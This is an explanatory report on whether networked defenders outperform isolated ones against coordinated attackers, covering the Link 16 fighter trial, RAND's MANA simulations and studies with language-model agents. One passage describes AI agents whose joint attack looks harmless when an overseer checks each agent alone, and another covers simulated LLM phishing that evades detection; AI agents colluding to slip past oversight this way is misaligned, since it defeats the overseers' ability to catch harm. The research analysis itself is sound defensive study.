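# Networked and isolated defenders under coordinated attack: what simulations, military trials and AI-agent studies show

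## What is being compared, and how success is measured

Defenders who face several attackers at once can each act only on what they see, or they can share information and divide the work. Military analysts and computer-security researchers have studied how much sharing information helps, and researchers who build groups of AI programs have recently begun to study it too. The answers depend a good deal on what the defenders share and what counts as a successful defence.

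Suppose ten guards each watch a different warehouse, and ten burglars have agreed to strike on the same night. Each guard can stop one burglar. If the guards have no contact, the result depends mostly on where the burglars go. If one goes to each warehouse, every guard has a fair chance. If all ten go to warehouse 3, its guard stops one and nine get in, while the other nine guards have no one to stop.

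If the guards have a radio that carries warnings, the guard at warehouse 1 can tell the others when he notices that a delivery driver's pass is forged, and they can start checking passes. The warning helps any guard who has not yet met a burglar posing as a driver. It helps nobody if all ten burglars show their passes in the same minute, and it does little for the guard at warehouse 3, who already knows that he is under attack.

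A shared picture would go further by giving every guard a screen that shows all ten warehouses and every burglar anyone has spotted. The other nine guards could then see that warehouse 3 is in trouble and run to help. But the screen doesn't assign guards to burglars. If each guard picks one of the ten burglars at random, the expected number of burglars nobody picks is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. A shared rule can be worse, because if all ten guards chase the burglar nearest the door, nobody chases the other nine.

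The guards still need a way to divide the burglars among themselves, so that each guard takes a different one. They need some shared information about the burglars to do this, but they do not always need to talk at the time. If their screens all show the same list, they could agree beforehand that guard 1 takes the first burglar, guard 2 the second, and so on.

Warning, shared picture and division are separate mechanisms, and a network can supply one without the others. Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001) make similar distinctions in *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, a book from a US Department of Defense research programme. They treat information sharing as an exchange between people or machines, and shared awareness as a state of mind in which several people understand the situation in the same way. They use "synchronisation" to mean arranging actions in time and space, and give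 the 19th-century habit of marching towards the sound of the guns as an example that needed no detailed plan.

Defenders who share what they see can do much better if they also agree on who does what. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four defenders protecting a region against two or four intruders, with a large language model choosing tasks for the agents on both sides. Defenders in two of the teams shared sightings of intruders and then chose their own tasks. One of these teams also held an auction, in which defenders exchanged bids until each task had a single taker. Intruders got in during 15% of the auction team's runs and 29% of the other team's, over 240 runs each (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6 to 22 percentage points). Most of the difference came from runs with four intruders, where it reached 31 points.

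The records of who chased whom suggest why. On a network that lost no messages, two or more defenders had committed to the same task in 68% of the once-a-second checks without the auction, and in none of the 2,035 checks with it. A known intruder had no pursuer 42% of the time without the auction and 13% of the time with it. Ullah and colleagues call the team without an auction "independent", but its members still shared their sightings. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of dividing tasks among defenders who already share sightings. It doesn't measure the benefit of sharing them, because every team did so.

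### Isolated and networked defenders

Isolated defenders act only on what they observe themselves, while networked defenders exchange observations, warnings or plans and may act on what others report. Most real defenders fall somewhere between the two. *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, analyses a US Air Force trial of the Link 16 data link. The pilots "without" the network in that trial still had voice radio, which could carry about three aircraft positions every ten seconds.

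A group's position on this scale depends partly on topology, meaning who can communicate with whom, and on latency, the delay between one defender's observation and its arrival at another. A fast aircraft's position is of little use to a pilot ten seconds later. It also matters whether defenders are allowed to act on a colleague's report and whether they can interpret what they receive. For this reason, Porche and Wilson (2006), in *The Impact of Network Performance on Warfighter Effectiveness*, modelled sensing, communication and interpretation separately when they simulated urban combat.

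A calculation in *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) shows why defenders might be expected to do better when they are more networked. Suppose a plan needs one particular piece of information, and each source independently has a 5% chance of holding it. The chance that at least one of *n* sources has it is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five sources, 40% for ten and 72% for twenty-five.

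Alberts, Garstka and Stein admit that they oversimplified the example to make the point. Its most important assumption is that the observations are independent. Ten guards who all watch the same camera have ten copies of one observation, so they gain nothing by pooling them. The formula also covers only whether somebody has the useful item, not whether they recognise it among everything else that arrives and then act on it. Alberts, Garstka and Stein also warn that closer linking is not better for every unit or every mission.

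### What makes an attack coordinated

An attack is coordinated when several attackers use a common plan or shared information to time, concentrate or divide their actions. Ten burglars who happen to choose the same night are not coordinated, even if the guards think they are.

The simplest form is the simultaneous attack, which leaves little time for warnings. Attackers can also concentrate on one point, as the burglars did at warehouse 3, and overwhelm the defenders there while the rest sit idle. Terminology varies between authors. *A Survey on Ethical Hacking* (2021) reserves "coordinated" for hackers who strike one target at the same time, and uses "distributed" for synchronised attacks on several targets or from several places. Both count as coordinated under the definition above. Moving help between sites is valuable when attackers concentrate, but there may be no help to spare if they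 spread out evenly.

Attackers can also divide the work by task. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey of ways to diagram attacks, gives the example of an intruder who attaches a keystroke recorder to an office computer while an accomplice keeps the computer's user away by having coffee with him. The survey found only one type of attack diagram that could represent steps in which several attackers act at once. The coffee would not raise an alarm on its own. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describes the same problem with AI agents, whose joint attack may look innocuous when an overseer examines each agent alone. Isolated defenders are poorly placed against this kind of attack because each may see only a harmless part. Warnings do not help much either, since a defender who has noticed nothing odd has no reason to send one, so the defenders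 need to compare their partial observations.

Finally, attackers can learn from each other's failures. When a guard at warehouse 1 turns away a burglar, the burglar tells the others that the forged pass no longer works, and they try the back fence. The other guards also learn from the failed attempt, so the two networks race to act on the same information.

The effects of sharing information and dividing the work can also be separated for attackers. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks* (2026) simulated phishing, fraudulent email meant to trick its reader, from several hijacked accounts in one email network. In one version, the accounts pooled their old correspondence but only one wrote to the victim. In the other, the remaining accounts sent supporting messages. Both versions evaded detection better than a single account did, and the supporting messages did substantially more damage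 than the pooled correspondence. The benefit of adding accounts diminished as their number grew. The accounts pooled background knowledge, not news of failed attempts, so the result is only indirect evidence of how fast attackers learn. It does fit the defence experiment, where acting together also helped more than sharing information alone.

### Counting the result

Four measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. A leaker is an attacker that gets past all defenders, and studies of air and missile defence often just count them. The fraction compromised is the share of sites, machines or team members that end up under the attackers' control. The loss-exchange ratio is the opponents' losses divided by one's own. In the RAND study, it is the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each friendly aircraft lost.

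These measures can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same battle. In the example below, which uses invented figures, ten attackers target ten sites, once with isolated defenders and once with networked ones. Every attacker that gets past the defenders reaches its goal.

| | Isolated defenders | Networked defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers destroyed | 6 | 4 |
| Attackers turned back | 0 | 5 |
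| Leakers | 4 | 1 |
| Defenders lost | 2 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 10% |
| Loss-exchange ratio | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Sites compromised | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The isolated defenders have the better loss-exchange ratio, but they let in four times as many attackers. A general trying to wear down an enemy air force might prefer that result, though people living at the sites probably would not. The last row favors the isolated defenders again, because the four attackers that got past them all broke into the same site, while the one that got past the networked defenders found passwords that opened five more sites. If attackers can spread after they get in, the number of entries is a poor measure of the final damage.

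Ullah and colleagues define the breach rate as the share of runs in which at least one intruder got in, so a run with one breach counts the same as a run with four. Their runs also stopped after 40 seconds, so the breach rate would overstate the success of a defence that only delays its attackers. Of the 254 four-intruder runs without a breach, 126 ended with an intruder still alive, and most of the surviving intruders were still closing on the region.

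Reporting both mission success and the level of compromise among team members gives a fuller picture of how well a team withstands attack than either measure alone. *DASH* (2025), a simulation of a team of human analysts, AI systems and ground robots, tracked both as attacks became more frequent. At the highest attack rate, the best-protected version of the team kept compromise below 0.15 for its AI systems and below 0.1 for its analysts, but it completed only about 70% of its missions.

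*Inadequacy of Cost per 'Kill' as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) argued that the cost of each enemy destroyed is a reasonable way to compare parts of a defence that do not affect each other, but can mislead when they do. Networked defenders affect each other by design, so scoring them one at a time can mislead. For example, a guard who stops nobody but spots a forged pass may have done more than any other guard, and only a measure of the whole defence would show it.

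### A fair comparison

To measure the effect of a network, a study has to hold constant the number of defenders, their sensors, their weapons or software tools, and what the attackers know about them. Sensors are easy to mismatch. If the networked side also receives pictures from a radar that the other side lacks, part of the improvement comes from the radar. In the Link 16 trial, radar aircraft guided both groups of fighters being compared, the groups differed only in their communications, and both faced the same opposing force.

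What attackers know about the network gets too little attention. Burglars who know about the shared screen can send one man to make a noise at warehouse 3 and draw the other guards away. If the attackers in a study don't know about the network, the study may overestimate how useful it will be a year later, when real attackers may have learned about it.

Even careful controls can leave the cause of a difference unclear. Ullah and colleagues gave every team in their main comparison the same language model, the same 30 starting positions and the same kind of opponent. They also tested a team in which one commander assigned all the tasks. Intruders breached that team's region in 32% of runs, compared with 15% for the auction team. But the commander almost never sent anyone out to look for intruders (16 of 39,077 assigned tasks), and intruders went unseen for 59% of their active time, compared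 with 41% for the auction team. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of central control from the effect of this particular model's tendency to keep defenders at home.

Tactics pose a harder problem. In their 1999 book, Alberts and colleagues caution that connecting a force without changing its organisation, doctrine and training may make it perform worse. A study that holds tactics fixed can therefore undervalue the network, while one that lets the networked side retrain measures the combined effect of the network and the retraining. Both designs are defensible, but readers need to know which one a study used.

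### The network-centric warfare hypothesis

The best-known claim that networking helps is David Alberts and John Garstka's network-centric warfare hypothesis. They argue that a well-networked force shares information better, which improves both the information and the force's shared awareness of the situation. This awareness, they argue, lets units coordinate themselves and speeds up command, which makes the force much more effective.

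Each step can fail separately. The ten guards who all chase the same burglar have excellent information and a common view of the situation but no coordination, and the simulated team without an auction was in nearly the same position. In 2001 Alberts and colleagues therefore split the claim into three sets of testable links: from sharing to awareness, from shared awareness to synchronised action, and from synchronised action to mission success. They expected the links to hold only under certain conditions. For example, information overload could stop shared information from becoming shared awareness.

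They also bluntly criticized the evidence then available. Experimenters had introduced new technology, observed the outcome and almost always declared success, without measuring enough in between to know what had happened or why. Part of the difficulty is that researchers cannot measure shared awareness directly and have to infer it from what people do and what they say when questioned. If a study reports only a better loss-exchange ratio or fewer attackers getting through, its results may show that the network helped, but not whether the defenders gained from earlier warnings, a common picture or a better division of the attackers among them.

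## How agent-based simulation tests the value of a network

A real battle happens once, so nobody can see how it would have gone with a slower radio. To measure a network's value, analysts therefore often use agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many agents each follow their own rules and the analyst observes what happens to the group.

Some questions are simple enough to answer without a simulation. When ten guards choose burglars at random, one line of arithmetic is enough to work out that 3.5 burglars are left unpicked on average. But there is no convenient formula if the guards can see only 50 metres, have to walk to the next warehouse and hear about burglars over a radio that sometimes fails. It is easier to program these rules and simulate what happens.

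### From rules to a fitted equation

An agent-based model has three parts, according to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026): the agents, an environment, and the mechanisms through which the agents affect each other. The guards' environment is a map of the ten warehouses. Both the burglars and the guards need rules. Each guard needs rules for sensing (he notices a burglar within 50 metres), movement (he walks towards the nearest burglar he knows of), communication (he reports each sighting, and the report arrives two seconds later nine times out of ten) and engagement (he catches a burglar within reach half the time).

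The computer then advances time in small steps. In each one, every agent looks around, reads any messages that have arrived, moves and acts. Wherever a rule contains a probability, the computer draws a random number, so the same burglar may get caught in one run but not in the next.

For that reason the analyst repeats each run many times. Suppose the guards succeed in 28% of 50 runs. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 50), or about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a small difference between two radios. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

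To find out what the radio contributes, the analyst varies it along with every other factor that might matter. Military modellers call this data farming, which *AsaPy* (2023), a paper on software for aerospace simulations, describes as deliberately generating data from a simulation through extensive designed experiments. The simplest design runs every combination of the chosen values. This can reveal interactions, such as a radio that helps only guards who can see far enough to have something to report. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for five factors with four values each to 4,096 for six. Sequential designs, which *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) recommends for computational experiments, need fewer runs because they use early results to choose later ones.

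Finally, the analyst fits an equation, called a metamodel or surrogate model, to the results. The usual method is regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. R-squared is the share of the variation in the results that the equation reproduces. A high R-squared means that the equation matches the simulation closely, but it is not evidence that the simulation is realistic.

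### Seven against a hundred

Porche and Wilson took all these steps in their 2006 study for the US Army. They used MANA (Map Aware Non-Uniform Automata), a combat simulator from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency. MANA divides the battlefield into square cells. Each agent has a "personality", a set of weights for how strongly friends, enemies, terrain and objectives attract or repel it. At every step, MANA calculates a penalty for each neighbouring cell, and the agent moves to the cell with the lowest penalty, with some randomness. Events such as coming under fire can temporarily switch the agent to a different personality.

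Each squad keeps one map of the enemies it has seen itself and another of the enemies that other squads have reported. A squad whose second map stays empty is isolated in the sense used here. Four numbers describe the link that fills it:

- capacity, the number of messages it can carry per time step
- latency, the number of steps before a message arrives
- reliability, the chance that an attempt to send a message succeeds (MANA keeps retrying failed messages)
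- accuracy, the chance that the link correctly passes on whether a contact is an enemy, friend, neutral or unknown

In the first scenario, six Blue infantry cross a town of about one square kilometre while trying to avoid 100 Red fighters, who start at random places and generally seek a fight. A seventh Blue unit has an indirect-fire weapon, which can hit targets its crew can't see, and its range covers the whole town. It fires only when the infantry send it a target. Red has no such link. The scenario tests this single link between the infantry and the weapon. It doesn't involve Blue defending a site or Red carrying out a coordinated attack.

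Porche and Wilson tried five capacities from 0 to 20 messages per step, latencies of 0, 2 and 4 steps, accuracies of 50% and 100%, and five reliabilities from 0 to 100%. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 150 combinations. They measured Blue's loss-exchange ratio, which they call the loss ratio, and after several attempts found an equation with an R-squared of 0.85. Setting reliability and accuracy to 100% in the equation gives these loss ratios:

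| Messages per step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.8 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Delay of four steps | 4.3 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

Porche and Wilson concluded that too little capacity could halve Blue's effectiveness. The benefit of adding more soon ran out, because extra capacity goes unused once the link can carry everything the infantry have to report. They looked at three individual runs to explain these results. The run with a limit of three messages per step ended with a loss ratio of 9.8, while the two with a limit of ten ended at 12.6 and 13.2. They inferred that the infantry sometimes had more than three messages to send.

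With no messages, the indirect-fire unit never fires, so comparing the 0 and 10 columns compares a force without artillery to a force with it. The network does make the artillery usable, but the doubling doesn't measure the value of sharing information between units that could each fight on their own. The fitted equation is also flawed, because in the zero column it predicts that delay lowers the loss ratio from 5.8 to 4.3 even though there are no messages to delay.

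Porche and Wilson report that latency changed effectiveness by as much as 50% for a given capacity. The equation for this scenario gives a loss of about 20% for a four-step delay. They found the same 50% figure in a later scenario with two infantry squads, but it looks more like a worst case than a typical effect.

They present the diminishing returns as evidence against some ambitious claims about networks. Metcalfe's law, in its popular form, holds that the value of a network grows with the square of its members, because *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Some Army writers went further and put information in an exponent:

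Combat power = ((manoeuvre + firepower + protection) × leadership)^information

(When information is zero, this formula gives every army a combat power of 1, whatever its size.) The simulation is evidence against the idea that more networking always brings larger gains. But it varied the capacity of one link, not the number of members, so it doesn't directly test Metcalfe's law.

### Congestion and sensing

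Radio networks slow down as more devices join them. Porche and Wilson cite measurements by Gupta, Gray and Kumar (2001), who found that the data rate available to each wireless device was inversely proportional to *n*^1.68, where *n* is the number of devices. Doubling the number of devices would leave each with 31% of its former rate, and the whole network would carry 38% less data.

For their second set of experiments, Porche and Wilson therefore made reliability depend on traffic. If *x* is the load as a fraction of capacity, the chance that a message gets through is −4.456*x*² − 0.875*x* + 1.0145. This is about 88% when the load is 10% of capacity, 66% at 20% and zero at 39%. They derived the curve from a separate radio simulator, with radios scattered over an area 25 km across, and then used it in a town about 1 km across.

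They also began varying how far Blue could see and how many targets each agent could engage per step. They ran each of the 720 combinations in the new design 50 times, for 36,000 runs in all. The fitted equation had an adjusted R-squared of 0.895 (the adjustment penalises extra terms). Detection range, capacity and latency all had substantial effects. The rate of engaging targets had no clear effect of its own.

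Porche and Wilson say that congestion lowered effectiveness overall, but their results don't isolate its effect. The congested runs also varied detection range and used capacities of 20 to 100, whereas capacities in the earlier runs stopped at 20. Loss ratios reached higher values in the congested runs than in the earlier ones. Running the same combinations with the congestion rule on and off would have isolated the effect.

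The third set, of 10,800 runs, added a second infantry squad with its own link to the indirect-fire unit and doubled the number of Red fighters. Detection range mattered most, but its value depended on communications. In the fitted equation, an extra cell of detection range is worth about twice as much with no delay as with a delay of four steps. This makes sense when one unit spots targets for another, since a distant sighting is useful only if it reaches the firing unit before the target moves. A study of only radios or only sensors could therefore badly misjudge the value of both.

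### Guarding the mosque

The fourth scenario is the closest to this report's subject, because Blue is defending a place and the attackers share an aim. Four Blue squads of twelve infantry guard the area around a mosque, with four drones to help them see and communicate. Six Red leaders try to reach the mosque, where Blue can't fire on them, and thirty security men stay with them whatever happens.

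In one version Blue has only direct-fire weapons, so soldiers have to see what they shoot at. More communication capacity and better drone sensors barely improved the loss ratio, and longer detection ranges for the infantry made it worse. The highest loss ratio came from a setting with the shortest infantry detection range. Porche and Wilson explain that the two sides were about evenly matched, so seeing farther led to more firefights, which killed people on both sides.

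In the other version, Blue also had an indirect-fire weapon, so it could fire at distant enemies as well as walk towards them. With this weapon, better drone sensors and more capacity both improved the loss ratio, and accurate reports mattered most. Porche and Wilson conclude that a force needs a minimum of suitable weapons before a network can improve its results.

Downes, Kwinn and Brown (2004), whom they cite, had reached a similar conclusion about infantry in towns. In a simulation with human players, they could not conclude that better-informed soldiers killed more or survived longer. In their own MANA runs, better awareness helped only when the soldiers also had support such as artillery or attack helicopters.

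The conclusion looks different if the measure is whether Blue did its job. Porche and Wilson ran the scenario again with several squad sizes and also recorded how often Blue kept every leader out of the mosque:

| | 6-man squads | 9-man squads | 12-man squads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss ratio, direct fire only | 1.64 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| Mean loss ratio, with indirect fire | 1.92 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
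| All leaders kept out, direct fire only | 10% | 17% | 28% |
| All leaders kept out, with indirect fire | 34% | 39% | 38% |

Doubling the size of the squads barely changed the loss ratio in the direct-fire case but nearly tripled the success rate. With twelve-man squads, adding indirect fire *lowered* the loss ratio and still raised the success rate by 10 points. (For an earlier batch of indirect-fire runs, Porche and Wilson give a mean loss ratio of 2.2, so even the direction of that change depends on which runs one uses.)

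Their equation for mission success also weakens the claim that networking was useless without indirect fire. It suggests that fast communications helped the poorly equipped direct-fire squads when reports were accurate and harmed them when many reports were wrong. With perfectly accurate reports and a middling drone range, the equation gives a success rate of about 23% for poor communications (10 messages per step, four steps late) and 54% for excellent ones (100 messages per step, no delay). When half the reports misidentify the contact, the rates are 16% for poor communications and 9% for excellent ones. These are fitted values at the edges of the experimental design, and Porche and Wilson give no measure of how well the equation fits.

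The infantry's detection range doesn't appear in that equation, so the finding that better sensing made things worse applies to the loss ratio. A commander ordered to keep six men out of a mosque would have little reason to reduce his soldiers' detection range.

Porche and Wilson suggest combining the two measures into one score, (1 − *w*)*L* + *wP*, where *P* is Blue's chance of success, *L* is its loss ratio, and *w* sets the weight given to success relative to losses. The loss ratios in the table's runs varied from about 0.5 to 5.7, while *P* can't exceed 1, so the loss ratio would dominate the score if the weights were equal. Reporting the two measures separately seems better.

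### Attackers who never learn

The Red fighters in these experiments follow fixed rules. They react to what is near them, but they never learn that Blue has a new radio, so they don't try to jam it or stay out of the infantry's sight. This limitation would matter more if the attackers being modeled were adaptive AIs.

Some evidence suggests that the attackers' choices matter more than anything the defenders can adjust. Ipekci and Lucas (2002, summarised by Porche and Wilson) used MANA to study guerrilla infiltration and found that attacker factors, especially stealth, had the most influence. The attackers could also cancel out the defenders' firepower by sending larger teams. If this holds more generally, varying four properties of the defenders' radio without varying the attackers leaves out the factors that matter most.

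Other simulations of the same period used different agents but had similar difficulties. Pernin, Moore and colleagues (2001) added commander agents to a simulator called SEAS. These agents could revise their decisions as battlefield information changed, and outcomes depended critically on how well the information systems performed. Honabarger (2006), in *Modeling Network Centric Warfare (NCW) with the System Effectiveness Analysis Simulation (SEAS)*, compared a networked force with degraded versions of it in a scenario resembling the Kosovo war, using thirty runs. Besides the result, he tried to measure the intermediate steps through detection distances and message loads. Those measures were of mixed use, and he fell back on counting kills as a rough final measure. Analysts can inspect every message and position in a simulation, but they still have to work out which of them show that the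 network is helping.

Comparisons with real events are harder to find. Porche and Wilson describe one case, in which Lauren, Stephen and Hore (2003) used MANA to model an infantry company surrounding a village in East Timor to capture one man. A later review, which used data and observations from commanders who had served there, seemed to support the model's results. In the simulation, adding an aerial observer helped the soldiers catch more opponents but also increased their own casualties, because the two sides met more often, the same mechanism as at the mosque. A favourable review of one operation is weak evidence for a simulator, and it doesn't validate the RAND scenarios, which had different forces, terrain and rules. Porche and Wilson say that more validation is needed.

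The problem extends well beyond military models. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a "replication crisis" in agent-based modelling, in which researchers could almost never reproduce published models and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. The paper also points out that a simulation can show only that a mechanism is *sufficient* to produce a result, since different mechanisms can produce the same one.

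### Agents that are language models

Researchers can now replace hand-written rules with a large language model, which takes a description of an agent's situation and chooses an action. This addresses an old complaint that the people in agent-based models are too simple. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations of human social behaviour and concluded that language models may make validation harder. Researchers can't readily see why a model made a choice, and the same input can produce different choices. The model's training data may also include descriptions of the phenomenon under study. Simulated officers might share information because real officers would, or because the training data contained a lot of writing about network-centric warfare.

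How much of this matters depends on what the agents represent. If they represent human soldiers, the researcher has to show that they behave like soldiers. If the study is about language-model agents, as in Ullah and colleagues' experiment with auctioning defenders, they don't need to resemble humans, but the researcher still has to show that the result doesn't depend on one model or one way of wording the instructions.

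The result of a simulation with language-model agents can depend on how the prompt describes them. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic character in two formats, one plain and one more descriptive. Cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3, from 30 paired runs). The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

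The rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. Two other models were also more sensitive to the rewording when playing copies of themselves, while DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive. Testing one agent at a time therefore won't reliably show how sensitive a group is.

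Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. When they changed the format of GPT-5.2's character descriptions, the type of action hardly changed (99.7% agreement), but the agents chose the same person to respond to only 55.1% of the time. In a study of networked defenders, a similar change might lead defenders to send as many warnings as before but to different colleagues, and a researcher who only counted messages would miss this.

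Some simulations are less fragile. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) tested an epidemic model with language-model agents and found it robust to changes in the prompt, but warns that such testing can become prohibitively expensive. A design like RAND's first one, with 150 combinations and 50 runs of each, would need 7,500 runs. Repeating it for every pairing of three prompt wordings and four language models would take 90,000 runs, with the agents consulting a model throughout.

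### What a simulation should report

Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at minimum, validation should match the model's purpose and include some outside evidence, such as human data, and results should come from multiple runs, with sensitivity checks where feasible. Ye and colleagues add a procedure for language-model simulations, in which researchers state their claim, choose and register the changes they will test, report how much the outcome moves, and limit the claim accordingly. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for similar checks in its title.

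The RAND study shows why researchers who simulate networks should also publish their code and raw results. Its coefficient tables for the two mosque cases appear to be swapped, since the one labelled "direct-fire" includes a term for the range of indirect fire. The graph in which better sensing hurts Blue uses a capacity of 148 messages per step, although the listed design stops at 100. Porche and Wilson also don't explain how they handled runs in which Blue lost nobody, which leave the loss ratio undefined. Readers can at least find these problems because Porche and Wilson printed their equations and designs in full.

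It would help most if reports stated plainly what the isolated side could do. In RAND's first scenario, that side had a weapon it could not aim, which made almost any working link look valuable. Readers also need to know whether the attackers could respond to the network and whether different measures of success gave the same result. Ye and colleagues distinguish real differences in the world, which limit a claim, from changes in presentation that ought not to matter. By that standard, Blue's need for indirect fire is a legitimate limit on the mosque result, and a commander can use it to judge when to expect the result to apply. He could learn very little about defence from a result that reversed when someone rewrote the defenders' instructions as a bulleted list.

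## Shared awareness and network shape in military trials and models

The US Air Force ran its Link 16 trial in the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, comparing F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had the data link. Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties in mock battles, which ranged from two Blue fighters against two Red ones to eight against sixteen. Red had only voice radio, and its capability stayed the same throughout. RAND reports these loss-exchange ratios, or kill ratios:

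| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

The ratio rose by a factor of about 2.6 both by day and by night. In daytime, Blue suffered about 24 of every 100 losses with voice alone and 11 with Link 16. In their 2001 book, Alberts and colleagues called the trial "compelling evidence" for network-centric warfare. But the Air Force had measured the outcome without establishing why it happened, and RAND tried to trace the steps between Link 16 and the higher ratio in its study.

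### What the data link changed

A typical group of four fighters used two voice channels. A controller aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, used one to describe where other aircraft were, and the four pilots used the other to talk to each other. Only one person could speak on a channel at a time, which limited voice reports to about three positions every ten seconds. With four fighters on each side plus the AWACS, that covered a third of the nine aircraft in the battle.

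A fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in those ten seconds, so a pilot who hears its old position has to estimate where it is now while listening for the next position.

Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots, and each slot can carry one aircraft's position. Every participant receives every transmission, and a cockpit screen shows these positions alongside those from the aircraft's own radar. The pilots therefore see nearly the same picture without having to piece it together from voice reports.

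RAND worked through the opening of a four-against-four battle to see what difference this makes. Two Blue fighters have two Red fighters on radar. The other two Red fighters are approaching from the edge of the area, where only the AWACS can detect them. With Link 16, all four Blue pilots see the distant pair at once. With voice, they learn about the pair only when the controller has time to describe it.

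RAND also scored the information each pilot had. A position less than a second old got full credit, one between one and ten seconds old got a quarter, and anything older got none. Link 16 scored much higher, but the weights make that almost inevitable, since a position reported by voice will rarely be less than a second old. The scores describe the difference between the two systems well enough, but they don't show that this difference caused the wins.

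Pilots told RAND that with Link 16 they spent less time working out where everyone was and had more time to decide what to do. The biggest change may have been for the wingman, who accompanies the leader of a pair. With voice alone, he spent nearly all his time gathering information and guarding against attacks from unknown directions. Link 16 let him attack too, which in RAND's view effectively doubled the pair's firepower.

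The pilots described three other changes in tactics. They could fit in more engagements before they ran low on fuel. They could steer towards an enemy that their own radar hadn't detected, and so start the fight from a better position. They could also set ambushes, in which one Blue fighter chased a Red one towards colleagues who were waiting with their radars off or hiding in a canyon. For this to work, the chasing pilot has to know where his colleagues are, and they have to know when he is coming.

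### What the trial leaves open

The trial compared a poor network with a rich one, so it doesn't show how F-15s would have done if each pilot had only his own radar. Blue was also on the offensive, and a kill ratio doesn't measure how many attackers a defending force would have let through.

The evidence for why Link 16 helped is weaker than the evidence that it did. RAND formally interviewed two pilots with Link 16 experience, one of whom had been a key participant in the trial, and discussed its findings with four others. Nobody had recorded how pilots gained awareness or made decisions during the battles. RAND calls its analysis "not fully conclusive" for lack of data, though elsewhere it says the interviews verify the chain of reasoning. Accounts from six pilots can make that reasoning plausible, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from earlier warning, from freed time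 or from using the wingman as a shooter. If most of it came from the wingman's new role, the improvement was largely due to a change in tactics that the network made possible.

### Agreement with and without a radio

A much smaller experiment did include people who could not communicate at all. In *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness* (Perla, Markowitz and colleagues, 2000), six teams of four played an online game called SCUDHunt. Three missile launchers were somewhere on a grid of 25 squares. Each player controlled different sensors, such as a satellite or a spy, and some gave false results. After every turn, each player listed the squares they would recommend attacking.

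The experimenters measured shared awareness by dividing the total number of squares the players named by the number of different squares named. If four players all name the same three squares, the score is 12/3 = 4. If their twelve squares are all different, it is 12/12 = 1.

Each team played six games, one for each combination of three kinds of communication and the presence or absence of a shared map of search results. The averages below come from the individual game scores that Perla and colleagues published:

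| | No shared map | Shared map |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Text chat | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Telephone | 2.40 | 2.59 |

Either a map or a conversation alone produced most of the gain. The map added 1.07 points when the players couldn't talk and less than 0.2 when they could. But in the F-15 trial, adding a shared picture to voice radio more than doubled the kill ratio. Time pressure is the most likely reason for the difference, since SCUDHunt players could talk for as long as they liked and the launchers didn't move.

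The map worked without conversation partly because teams had habits. Perla and colleagues noticed that teams with a fixed routine for placing their sensors seemed to agree more. The map didn't show which sensor had produced which result, but a player who knew where a colleague usually started could work it out.

These scores measure agreement, so four players who confidently choose the same three wrong squares get a perfect 4. Perla and colleagues had the data to check accuracy but not the time, and they wondered how often one strong personality had led a team astray. Teams also differed a good deal, and one never scored above 2.2, whatever tools it had.

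### How far a message has to travel

Every aircraft on Link 16 can receive messages directly from every other aircraft. But in many networks, a message has to pass through other members, and the topology determines how many. Anthony Dekker, an analyst at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, studied which features of a topology matter in combat.

The intelligence coefficient, one of Dekker's measures, rates how well information from sensors reaches the units that can shoot. In *Applying the FINC Methodology to the Land Environment*, Dekker reported that this coefficient alone predicted 95% of the variance in performance in a simulated search-and-manoeuvre task.

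Another candidate was node connectivity, the smallest number of members whose loss would split the network. A star network, in which everyone communicates through a central hub, has a node connectivity of 1 because losing the hub cuts everyone off. Dekker and Colbert (2004) argued in *Network Robustness and Graph Topology* that node connectivity was the most useful measure of robustness. Dekker's *Simulating Network Robustness for Critical Infrastructure Networks* supported this, as most networks under targeted attack began to fail when the number of attacks equalled their node connectivity. Connectivity also improved performance in Dekker's 2004 combat simulation.

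Dekker's later paper, *Network Topology and Military Performance* (2005), reached a different result. It pitted 30 networked agents against 60 isolated but otherwise identical ones until one side was dead. Each agent could see up to four squares away and shoot up to eight, so an isolated agent could use only half its weapon's range. A networked agent could hit an enemy that only a colleague had seen, and that enemy couldn't shoot back at an agent it couldn't see.

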